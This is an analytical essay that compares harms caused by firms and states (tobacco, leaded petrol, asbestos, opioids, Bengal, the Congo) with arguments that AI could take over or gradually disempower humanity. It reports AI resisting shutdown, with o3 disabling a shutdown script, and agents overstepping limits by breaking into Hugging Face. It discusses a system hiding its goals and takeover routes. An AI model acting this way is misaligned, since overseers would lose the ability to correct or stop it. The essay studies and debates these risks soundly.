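*Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2023) puts the combined deaths from tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels at 19 million a year, or 34% of all deaths. It calls this a likely underestimate, partly because the total leaves out lead and prescription opioids, and also gives a figure of 33 million based on higher estimates for each product.

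*Commercial Determinants of Noncommunicable Diseases in the WHO European Region* (Eckhardt, 2024) attributes nearly 7,500 deaths a day in Europe and central Asia to commercial products and working conditions, about a quarter of the region's total. Smoking causes 1.15 million of these deaths a year, according to DW's *WHO says these industries kill 2.7 million a year in Europe* (2024). The Baking Association of Canada's *WHO report says ultra-processed foods lead to significant number of deaths* attributes about 252,000 deaths to salt and 117,000 to processed meat, and others to sugary drinks.

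Such totals show that these products greatly affect health, but they are poor measures of the harm firms have caused. People add some of the salt themselves. The figure of 33 million includes deaths from all unhealthy diets, even those that are unhealthy because they contain too little fruit. It also counts a death twice if both smoking and diet contributed to it, because it simply adds together the deaths attributed to each cause.

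The estimate for fossil fuels compares the real world with one that has the same wealth and medicine but no smoke. If fossil fuels had disappeared with nothing to replace them, many people would have died from a lack of heating, fertiliser and hospital power. Tobacco has no comparable benefits, so its total is much easier to interpret as harm.

### Companies that governed by force

Some firms have held the powers of a state. The English East India Company conquered Bengal with its own army and in 1765 won the right to collect the province's taxes. When drought ruined the rice crop in 1769, the Company spent little on relief and kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported to London that revenue in 1771 had been higher than before the famine, and that officials had used force to keep it up.

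The often-quoted toll of ten million comes from Hastings's estimate that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. No one had counted the population, and he had not been in Bengal at the time. William Dalrymple, drawing on research by the historian Rajat Datta, puts the toll nearer 1.2 million. The drought would have caused hunger under any ruler, so it is uncertain how many of the deaths the Company caused, even on the lower figure.

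The Congo Free State was formally a state, but Leopold II of Belgium owned it personally. European powers recognised him as its sovereign in 1885, and he ran it for profit, partly through companies to which he granted land and police powers. Soldiers and company guards took women hostage until their husbands brought in enough rubber. They shot people who resisted, and cut off hands to prove they had not wasted bullets.

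Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* popularised an estimate that the Congo's population fell by ten million, or about half. The first general census took place in 1924, so the starting population is a guess. Some demographers working backwards from later counts find a loss of a few million or less. These figures include people who fled and children who were never born. Sleeping sickness and other diseases probably killed more people than guns did, though forced labour and hunger helped the diseases spread.

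### The firm, the customer and the state

It is fairly clear who held power in Bengal under the East India Company and in the Congo under Leopold II, but the number of deaths attributable to consumer products does not establish who is to blame for them.

Tobacco companies can only partly defend themselves by saying that their customers chose to smoke. Many smokers knew the risks, but most daily smokers in the United States first tried cigarettes before they were 18, and nicotine makes it hard to stop. WHO reports that over 60% of smokers in the countries it surveyed intend to quit. The defence doesn't apply to the 1.6 million non-smokers killed each year by second-hand smoke. Ten years of deaths at that rate would total 16 million, close to the lowest estimate for China's famine of 1959–61. Children who breathed exhaust fumes had no choice either, and asbestos workers often didn't know what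 they were breathing.

Another defence is that someone else would have sold the product. This is fairly convincing for a single cigarette company, whose rivals would have taken its customers, but an entire industry can't use it. The defence is weak for leaded petrol because General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey controlled the additive through a joint company, Ethyl, and General Motors' researchers knew that alcohol also stopped engines knocking.

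States share the responsibility because they can restrict sales and often haven't. Gilmore and colleagues argue that governments have helped firms cause harm when they should have held the firms to account. American regulators approved a label for OxyContin suggesting that the drug's slow release made abuse less likely. Only 41 countries, with 12% of the world's people, tax tobacco as heavily as WHO recommends. In China the tobacco firm is itself a state monopoly, and it sells more than 40% of the world's cigarettes.

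No one can divide the blame exactly, but even if firms bore only a quarter of the responsibility for tobacco deaths, their share would be about 1.75 million deaths a year.

### What firms knew and how the harms ended

| Harm | Early warning | Main steps that ended or reduced it | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Cancer studies, 1950 | World treaty, 2003 | 53 years, and sales continue |
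| Leaded petrol | Deaths of refinery workers, 1924 | National phase-outs; Algeria ends the last sales for cars, 2021 | 97 years |
| Asbestos | British government report on factory workers, 1930 | Bans in Britain (1999) and the United States (2024) | 69 and 94 years |
| Prescription opioids | Reports of OxyContin abuse, late 1990s | Lawsuits and stricter prescribing; prescriptions peak in 2012 | About 15 years |
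| Company rule in Bengal | Famine, 1770 | The British government takes over, 1858 | 88 years |
| Congo Free State | Open letter by the American visitor George Washington Williams, 1890 | Belgium takes over, 1908 | 18 years |

By 1953, tobacco executives knew of the evidence linking smoking to cancer. That year they met in New York and agreed on a campaign to cast doubt on it. In 1963, a lawyer for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. Taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free laws and health warnings gradually cut smoking. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 12% in 2022. Worldwide, the number of tobacco users fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, according to PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025), even though the population grew by about two billion.

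The asbestos firms also kept quiet about what they knew. In 1935 the president of one American manufacturer wrote to another firm's lawyer that the less said about asbestos, the better off their firms would be. An affiliate of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about how addictive OxyContin could be, and Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to further crimes in 2020.

The makers of leaded petrol knew that lead could kill, because five workers died in 1924 after making the additive at a New Jersey refinery. They could not have known the full harm to children. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence that low levels of lead reduce IQ to 1979. The official American threshold for concern about a child's blood lead was once 60 micrograms per decilitre and is now 3.5. But the makers had good reason to look for such harm,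 and for decades the industry paid for most of the research on the additive's safety.

The American phase-out began in 1975, before the IQ evidence, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. Once a government acted, exposure fell quickly. Shanghai started removing lead from petrol in 1997, and the share of its children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8% to 25.7% within a year, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

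The harm from opioids was harder to stop. American doctors roughly halved their opioid prescribing between 2012 and 2020, but many users had already turned to heroin and then to illegally made fentanyl. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries* estimates that the health burden of all drug use in the United States rose by 124% between 2010 and 2023.

The East India Company and Leopold lost their territories to other governments. Parliament tightened its control over the Company from 1773, after the Company's finances collapsed, but ended Company rule only after the Indian rebellion of 1857. Bengal suffered mass starvation again under the British government, in the famine of 1943. In the Congo, missionaries' photographs and a British consul's report turned foreign opinion against Leopold, and Belgium took over the territory.

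### Slow deaths and state killing

China's famine killed between 5.5 and 15 million people a year, depending on the estimate. Tobacco's annual death toll falls within that range, but it is spread over a world population about twelve times China's during the famine, and it has continued for decades. The Bhopal gas leak of 1984, the best-known sudden disaster caused by a firm, injured more than half a million people and killed between about 4,000 and 16,000, fewer than tobacco kills every day.

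Tobacco victims are also usually much older than famine victims. The smokers in Doll's study of doctors lost ten years of life on average, but smoking kills only about half of lifelong smokers, so those it kills lose about twenty years. A child who starves may lose sixty. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths therefore narrows or reverses the gap between tobacco and the great famines, but tobacco's toll is still large.

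People could also refuse a cigarette, at least before they were addicted, whereas starving Ukrainians could not leave once Moscow had closed the borders. Firms that sell products have no army to stop a government from taxing or banning them. When governments fail to act, it is usually because they don't want to or have not yet noticed the harm, since the victims die one at a time in hospital of diseases that also have other causes.

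Asbestos deaths continue long after sales stop, because mesothelioma usually appears decades after someone inhales the fibres. More than twenty years after Britain's ban, mesothelioma was still killing over 2,000 people there every year. The Soviet death rate, by contrast, was back to normal a year after the famine.

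## Arguments that AI could displace humanity

Researchers can roughly count the victims of famines, wars and cigarettes, but the case that AI could do more harm than states and firms rests mainly on two arguments, one about takeover and one about gradual disempowerment.

### The takeover argument in six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the takeover argument into six premises about the period up to 2070:

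1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. These systems will make plans and understand how having power over people would affect them.
2. Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to use.
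4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the conclusion. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance would give the conclusion only 26%, and someone who gave each 60% would give it less than 5%. A reader can therefore find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. Carlsmith thought the conclusion improbable but far too likely to ignore. The calculation covers only this route to catastrophe.

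The premises could hold without a sudden leap in AI abilities or a single system that rules the world. Many systems could each gain some power until people had little left. Carlsmith thinks this would differ from ordinary accidents, such as nuclear contamination, because the systems would work against attempts to stop them.

Writers on AI risk often compare people with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people control much of how AI systems develop.

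### Why different goals could lead to power-seeking

The argument is plausible only if AI systems would seek power without being designed for conquest. Its defenders expect this because of instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate steps help with almost any goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares these steps to refuelling, since almost all drivers need to stop for fuel wherever they are going.

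*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. The system can't finish if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a system with a different goal might leave the ball at the bottom. Extra energy and computing power would help it get past obstacles. None of this requires a survival instinct or any dislike of people, and the same steps would help a system cure a disease or raise a firm's profits.

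Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a mathematical version of this idea. Suppose a system can choose between two doors. The first leads to being switched off, which is a single outcome. The second leads to a choice of three other outcomes. If we assign values to all four outcomes at random, the best one is behind the second door three times out of four. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, the best one is there 99 times out of 100. Staying on is therefore the better choice for most possible goals, because it leaves more options open.

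But developers don't choose goals at random. A system whose training rewarded it for accepting shutdown might value that outcome highly, however many alternatives it had. The proof also assumes a system that always finds the best plan. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to such results, including Turner's and an earlier one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Avoiding an off switch is also far short of permanently disempowering humanity, so while instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect some pressure towards power-seeking, it is much weaker evidence for conquest.

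### The strongest form of the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). They expect sufficiently capable systems to “want” things, which the book's *Resources for Chapter 3* defines as reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, whether or not the system feels anything. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale, since it changes its plans whenever its opponent blocks them but keeps playing for a win. MIRI argues that long, complicated tasks require the same persistence, so companies that train AI for such tasks will also make it persistent.

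Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, so the system may learn a stand-in for the goal they intended. MIRI compares this with human evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar and fat because these once went with good nutrition, and later invented junk food, which satisfies the taste without providing the nutrition. A stand-in goal could likewise work well in training but lead to very different behaviour once a system had new options.

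Tests might not reveal that an AI is dangerous, because a system can answer questions about ethics correctly without acting on those values later, and a system too weak to resist its developers has a reason to behave well. MIRI therefore expects the decisive test to come when a system is powerful enough to overpower humanity and failure would leave no second chance. People could die because they use resources the system has other uses for, or because they might build a rival to it. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also on the book's website, argues that even a curious or artistic AI, which some people hope would keep us around, could satisfy those preferences better without us.

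Lawfare's review of the book calls its thesis unproven. The reviewer says the thesis depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. In the reviewer's view, weaker systems might fail in obvious ways and give developers time to learn. MIRI replies that many of the relevant problems don't appear in weaker systems, but this also means there is little direct evidence for them.

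Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that the goals AI systems learn would go so badly wrong. Image generators learn from examples what faces look like, and they almost never leave out the nose. AI systems may learn human values about as accurately. This is a good reply to the fear that values are too complicated for AI to learn. It doesn't answer MIRI's main worry, that a system could understand our values and still not act on them.

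### Would a more intelligent system win?

Grace also questions whether greater intelligence would bring control of the world. A genius living in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of the American's advantage comes from other people's accumulated knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and even the mathematician John von Neumann could not have quickly done that work alone. We therefore shouldn't expect a system slightly cleverer than one person to invent better weapons by itself. AI systems may also lack money, allies, legal rights and people's trust.

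This objection is strong against a takeover by one slightly superhuman system but weaker against a takeover by many, and a company that has trained one system can run many copies if it has enough computers. A hundred thousand copies would be more like the Manhattan Project than like a single genius such as von Neumann. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. They would still need access to factories, money or weapons, which people might refuse.

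Her other main objection is that conquest is worthwhile for few goals. Taking over the universe might slightly improve someone's love life, but the effort would far outweigh the benefit. An AI system trying to raise Amazon's market share might persuade everyone to buy far too much, but murder might never be its best option. Many goals are also short-term. A system whose only goal is to win the current chess game has no reason to spend years gathering resources.

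Conquest might be much cheaper for a very capable system than for a person, so the comparison with human goals only goes so far. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* treats takeover as rational only if a system's incentives favour it overall, and suggests that many takeover plans would require a fair amount of patience. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have many strange goals, including some that no amount of resources would satisfy. One such system might be enough, but only if people and other AI systems couldn't stop it. Nobody yet knows how common such goals would be or how much a takeover would cost, and Grace considers the risk a reasonable concern though not overwhelmingly likely. (She also points out that a similar argument would predict that corporations destroy the world.)

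### Power stations, off switches and slow adoption

SE Gyges (2026) objects in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that people can turn off an AI system they don't like, because they supply all the electricity, hardware and maintenance it constantly needs. Gyges would start to worry about a system that could obtain its own power, parts and guarded warehouse, but thinks we are nowhere near that. Gyges also argues that AI systems mostly do what people tell them, and that smarter systems are better at working out what people really want.

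The argument that AI depends on people for electricity and hardware is convincing for the systems of 2026. It also makes sudden extinction less plausible, since a system that killed its maintenance workers would soon stop running. But an off switch only helps if someone notices a problem and is willing to turn the system off. A company might keep a profitable system running despite warning signs, and a hospital that relied on it might have no replacement ready. A misaligned system that depended on people would also have a reason to hide its goals until it no longer needed them. This last reply creates a problem for those who use it, because it means good behaviour is not evidence of safety. Researchers would need a way to examine a system's goals directly, and MIRI thinks they are still far from having one.

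In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is closer to electricity than to a new species, and that a powerful invention can take decades to change society. Factories, for example, needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones.

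History supports their view that hospitals, courts and power grids, where mistakes can do serious harm, adopt technology slowly. Slow adoption gives less protection against a system that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Competition might also lead firms to rely on AI before they have good reason to trust it. If change does take decades, a sudden takeover would be less likely, but people could still gradually lose influence.

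### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and cooperation.
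3. AI could replace people in most of these roles, and competition would push institutions to let it.
4. Institutions that needed people less would drift away from what people want, and this drift in one area would make it worse in others.
5. People would eventually lose so much influence that they could not regain it.

In the United States, about 60% of economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others to people, but AI might be able to do those too. A firm that kept people in charge of every decision could then lose to a faster rival. Fewer people would train for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make AI even harder to do without.

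Workers could be at risk even while their pay is rising. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. People could still get income from shares or government payments, but they would have lost the ability to strike. They would also have less influence as consumers if more of the economy served AI systems.

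States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the need for educated workers helped push South Korea and Taiwan towards democracy. A government also can't safely abuse the groups its soldiers and police come from, but AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could weaken this check. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft and explain laws.

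Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national output that a government can raise by taxing labour:

(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to taxes. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, the government can raise at most about 46% of output from labour. If capital receives 90%, the limit falls below 10%. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI models to replace lost revenue. This could pay for public services, but it wouldn't make the government depend on its workers again. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about redistribution, since people who live on state payments have less leverage over the state.

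Culture is the hardest of the three to assess. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most material, harmful ideas might no longer face this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of “Sydney”, a sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate it easily. The harm was small, and the example shows only that a pattern can spread through AI training. Dependence on people was also never a strong safeguard, since foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries without destroying the society that practised it.

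### Do oil states neglect their citizens?

States with large oil revenues, which political scientists call rentier states, need less tax from their citizens. They therefore offer a partial test of what happens when states need people less. Irwin et al. and Kulveit et al. both use them as a warning.

The evidence that oil money harms democracy is suggestive but disputed. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But oil may not have been the cause, since many Gulf states were monarchies before they exported any. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after about 1980, when more governments had taken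 control of oil profits from foreign companies.

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family became rich while most of the population stayed poor. But people can prosper without being needed as workers. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and education, and many have well-paid government jobs, though they have little say in how the country is run. Being needed does not guarantee people power either. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, and for decades they had few rights, even though the economy could not run without them.

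Norway, the best-known exception, has remained a democracy and saves most of its oil income in a fund for future generations. It was already a stable democracy with capable public institutions when companies found large oil reserves there in 1969, which suggests that what a country is like beforehand matters. This is encouraging for democracies that adopt AI. But the fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of government spending, and most of the rest comes from taxes on people and ordinary businesses. Because Norway has always needed its taxpayers, we can't learn from it what would happen to a democracy that stopped needing them.

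Even the harsher oil states have needed some of their people. When Iranian oil workers went on strike in 1978, they cut off much of the Shah's revenue, and his government fell after the army stopped defending it in February 1979. A state with AI workers and AI soldiers might survive both a strike and an army's refusal to defend it. The oil states moderately support the claim that people lose political influence when a government doesn't need their taxes. They are poor evidence that such governments let people starve, and no oil state has ever been able to do without people completely.

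### Would people resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises accounts of gradual displacement, including Kulveit and colleagues', for considering only feedback that makes the problem worse and overlooking how societies push back. It argues that expectations can change what happens, as in a bank run, when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Similarly, workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI may strike or demand new laws long before it can replace them. The paper predicts that such conflicts will redirect or reverse the process, or produce sudden changes.

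This criticism matters because a loss of influence is permanent only if resistance fails. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why it might. Strikes achieve little once AI can do the work, surveillance could stop protests before they grow, and a country that restricted AI might fall behind its rivals. These mechanisms are possible, but there is little evidence of how strong they would be. The critique is persuasive against the idea of a smooth and inevitable decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

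Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep the right to take decisions back, have some replacement for the AI, and have institutions able to make the change. An airline can let an autopilot do most of the flying and still keep pilots who can take over. If it stops training pilots, it may keep the legal right to turn off the autopilot but lose any practical way to use that right.

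Timing could also make resistance difficult. Workers have the most leverage while employers still need them, but wages may be rising then and the danger may look remote. Once the harm is obvious, a strike may have little effect. Governments took decades to act on early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol, even though neither product could weaken voters' power to demand a ban, as AI might.

### How the evidence has changed since 2025

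| Premise | Evidence since 2025 | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build highly capable systems that plan | AI became an essential tool for finding security flaws | Stronger, but unproven for war and politics |
| Companies and governments have strong incentives to build them | AI companies gained more money and government business | Well supported |
| Unintended power-seeking is hard to prevent | Models mostly follow instructions, with some serious failures | Disputed |
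| Power-seeking will cause vast damage and disempower humanity | No comparable event | Conjecture |
| AI can replace people in most economic roles | Young workers lost ground in some jobs | Early and partial support |
| Institutions will neglect people they no longer need | No new test | Mixed support from oil states |
| People will be unable to reverse the loss | No direct test | Conjecture |

Evidence on power-seeking has changed the most, although researchers disagree about what it means. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) found no public example of such behaviour in an AI system. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then studied a similar test and found that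 models complied once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Confusion about priorities therefore explains the behaviour better than a drive to survive, at least in this test.

The Hugging Face attack is open to a similar dispute. Gyges argues that OpenAI had told the agents to hack and that they simply hacked the wrong target. That explanation counts against the idea that the agents had a secret plan for conquest, but gives some support to MIRI's claim that a persistent system may cross limits its developers care about while pursuing an assigned goal.

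Evidence on jobs is also limited. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Irwin and colleagues cite, found that employment in jobs exposed to AI had fallen among young workers but not among experienced ones. This falls far short of showing that an economy can do without human workers.

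## Corporations, states and conquerors as analogies for advanced AI

No AI system has yet tried to take over a country, so both sides of the debate argue by analogy. Sceptics point to corporations, which are powerful and often pursue harmful goals but have not destroyed humanity. People who fear takeover point to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred soldiers brought down empires of millions.

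### Putting “corporation” in place of “AI”

Grace tests the case for catastrophe by replacing “AI” with “corporation” throughout. In simplified form, the two versions look like this:

| Step | Advanced AI | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| They pursue goals | Developers will build systems that pursue goals, because these are useful | Owners build firms that pursue goals, because these make money |
| The goals are bad for people | Nobody knows how to give a system exactly the right goals, and the wrong ones could be disastrous | Nobody knows how to give a firm exactly the right goals, and a firm that only maximises revenue may badly harm society |
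| They can take control | Systems cleverer than any person will gain power, either quickly or bit by bit | Firms have far more intelligence than any one person, so they will gain power in the same way |
| Conclusion | The future will probably be very bad | The future will probably be very bad |

A few of the original supporting points, such as those about how engineers train AI systems, don't fit firms. Grace leaves them out because she doesn't think the argument depends on them.

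Most people don't expect corporations to end humanity, so something in the argument must be false or missing. Grace considers some possible explanations: firms consist of people who can restrain them, they may not be clever enough, or they may not pursue their goals consistently. But she says anyone who relies on such a difference should add it to the original argument. The argument would then need a further premise, for example that AI systems will be cleverer than whole organisations and won't need the cooperation of people who could refuse. This is a bigger claim and needs its own evidence.

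Substituting firms for AI in the argument is useful for finding gaps, but it is weak evidence that AI is safe. An argument can fail for firms and succeed for AI if the missing premise is true of AI. The record of firms is also evidence only against the prediction of extinction. A prediction that powerful firms with bad goals would do great harm would have been correct, since tobacco alone has killed tens of millions of people.

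### Boeing, Go and employees who refuse

A reply in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* supplies several of the missing differences. (Arbital was a reference website, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI.) A firm does far better than an individual when it can divide the work. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as one Boeing's staff can design together. But many tasks can't be divided. Arbital's example is a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010. Even its strongest employee would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

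Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Firms are often less shrewd than their cleverest employee, and an outsider can often see a better plan than the one a firm is following. A firm also thinks no faster than its staff, however many people it hires. It can't copy its best engineer, and its attempts to improve how it makes decisions often just add more rules.

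Employees also have interests of their own. Tobacco companies have acted ruthlessly towards outsiders, but their staff might balk at a plan that would kill them too. A manager who had a rival's chief executive murdered would also risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to other people in the firm.

People's ability to refuse can be a strong check if they decide independently. If a plan needs twenty employees and each has a 10% chance of refusing, all twenty would go along with it only about 12% of the time. Twenty copies of one AI system might all make the same choice, so with the same 10% chance of refusal, the plan would go ahead 90% of the time. Developers train AI systems to refuse harmful requests, but the copies would share any flaw in that training.

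Real employees influence one another, and the tobacco and asbestos firms found enough people willing to keep quiet for decades. Employees' refusal to cooperate is therefore much better protection against a plan that would kill them than against one that would harm strangers.

Arbital contrasts firms with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a system could rewrite its own algorithms, think much faster than people and run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. With a two-month lead over rival projects, it might get so far ahead that no one could stop it. A firm, by contrast, always has to deal with governments, customers and other firms that think as fast as it does.

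AI systems already have the advantages of speed and copying, but it is much less certain that they will cooperate perfectly or pursue a goal single-mindedly. Grace suggests that they might instead behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who would forecast sales and plan strategy but wouldn't build technology to control everyone's brains just because it would help Walmart. Such a system would have more in common with a firm than with a paperclip maximiser, so part of Arbital's reply assumes the single-mindedness that Grace disputes.

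Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that Grace's objections either have answers already or disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. In their version, developers keep building more capable systems until some of them could disempower humanity. Corporations may be a poor guide to such systems, partly because firms have better tools than in the days of the East India Company but are run by people with much the same brains. Grace demanded that the argument include a difference between AI and firms, and AI systems would supply one if they keep improving. The argument still has to show that the more capable systems would have dangerous goals.

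Arbital also objects when people say that "corporations are the real danger" without first arguing that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely. This is fair, but by the same standard, someone who says that AI is the real danger has to address the harm firms have already done.

### Are governments a better comparison?

Some governments are more powerful than any corporation. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, roughly ten times the revenue of the largest American company, and commands a military. We should compare the most powerful AI systems with the most powerful human organisations, whose record is much worse than that of corporations. Governments caused the deadliest wars and famines of the twentieth century, and they built nuclear arsenals that they might have used because of a false alarm. Grace's argument leads to a less absurd prediction when “AI” is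 replaced with “government” rather than “corporation”.

Firms may have a better record than states partly because governments restrain them. No state lets a company keep its own nuclear weapons, and a company that challenged a powerful government would probably lose. The East India Company, which had its own army and little to restrain it in Bengal, behaved much more like a state. The record of ordinary companies may therefore be a poor guide to an AI system that no government could control.

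It is still unclear whether the record of governments supports concern about AI takeover. Sceptics can point out that no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted for ever, and that even the worst left most of humanity alive. But technology might remove these limits, and avoiding nuclear war may have taken some luck. Governments are also supposed to serve their citizens, a duty a misaligned AI system would not have, and voters in a democracy can remove a bad government.

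Arbital's points about firms also apply to governments, which consist of people who think at human speed and sometimes refuse orders. Governments are good evidence that a powerful organisation can do immense harm before anyone can stop it, but they don't help much in judging whether an AI system that needed no soldiers or officials would do more.

### AI as a relative of markets and bureaucracies

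Grace uses corporations as an analogy for AI systems with their own goals. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think this analogy is wrong. In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), they argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. The title refers to a popular internet joke that compares these models to shoggoths, monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that began as artificial servants and rebelled against their creators.

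*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense large amounts of information into a simpler form. A market price sums up what people want and what goods cost to make, so a buyer doesn't need to know the details. Officials use categories and statistics to simplify a population. A language model condenses text that people have written, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants.

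In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They add that people have long made the same mistake about nations and markets, often describing them as if they had intentions.

Their view is not very reassuring, since markets and bureaucracies have transformed societies and done great harm. Every summary leaves something out, and some people lose as a result. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators mixed good wheat with worse wheat until the blend barely qualified for the higher grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble describing what AI is doing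 to them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also cites the false harvest reports behind China's famine. A government that relied on language models trained to avoid politically awkward subjects might likewise fail to see a disaster. An automated system may also apply its old categories to an unusual case with misplaced confidence, where an official might rethink the rule.

Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI would give rulers perfect control. Officials who now falsify statistics could learn to write documents that mislead a model. Repression also makes unrest harder to predict, because people who are afraid to protest provide little data for a model to learn from. They tentatively bet that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear.

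If the category-error claim is right, it counts against the takeover argument, which assumes that AI systems pursue goals. It hardly affects the argument that AI could gradually disempower people, which doesn't depend on that assumption. Like Farrell and Shalizi, Kulveit and colleagues treat AI as something that changes how markets and states work, but they expect much worse results.

### AI systems that carry out long tasks alone

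In early 2025, Farrell and colleagues noted that even the newest reasoning models regularly started from a conversation with a person. By 2026, companies were letting models work alone for hours on programming and research tasks. Software around the model lets it use tools and returns the results to it, so it can divide a job into steps, detect a mistake and try another method. A library card catalogue, to which Farrell and colleagues compared language models, does none of this.

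Whether AI systems are agents depends on the definition. If an agent is anything that reliably steers towards an outcome, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "wanting", then these systems are agents to some degree. Farrell and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which intelligent agents build new models of a changing world, revise them as evidence comes in, and design new goals. AI systems in 2026 do some of this revising while they work, but they mostly get their main goals from people.

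Evidence on how AI models behave during long tasks is mixed. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues in which models tended to become "hot messes" as they went on reasoning. A model like that would be more likely to blunder than to carry out a secret plan. The break-in at Hugging Face, however, suggests that models are more persistent.

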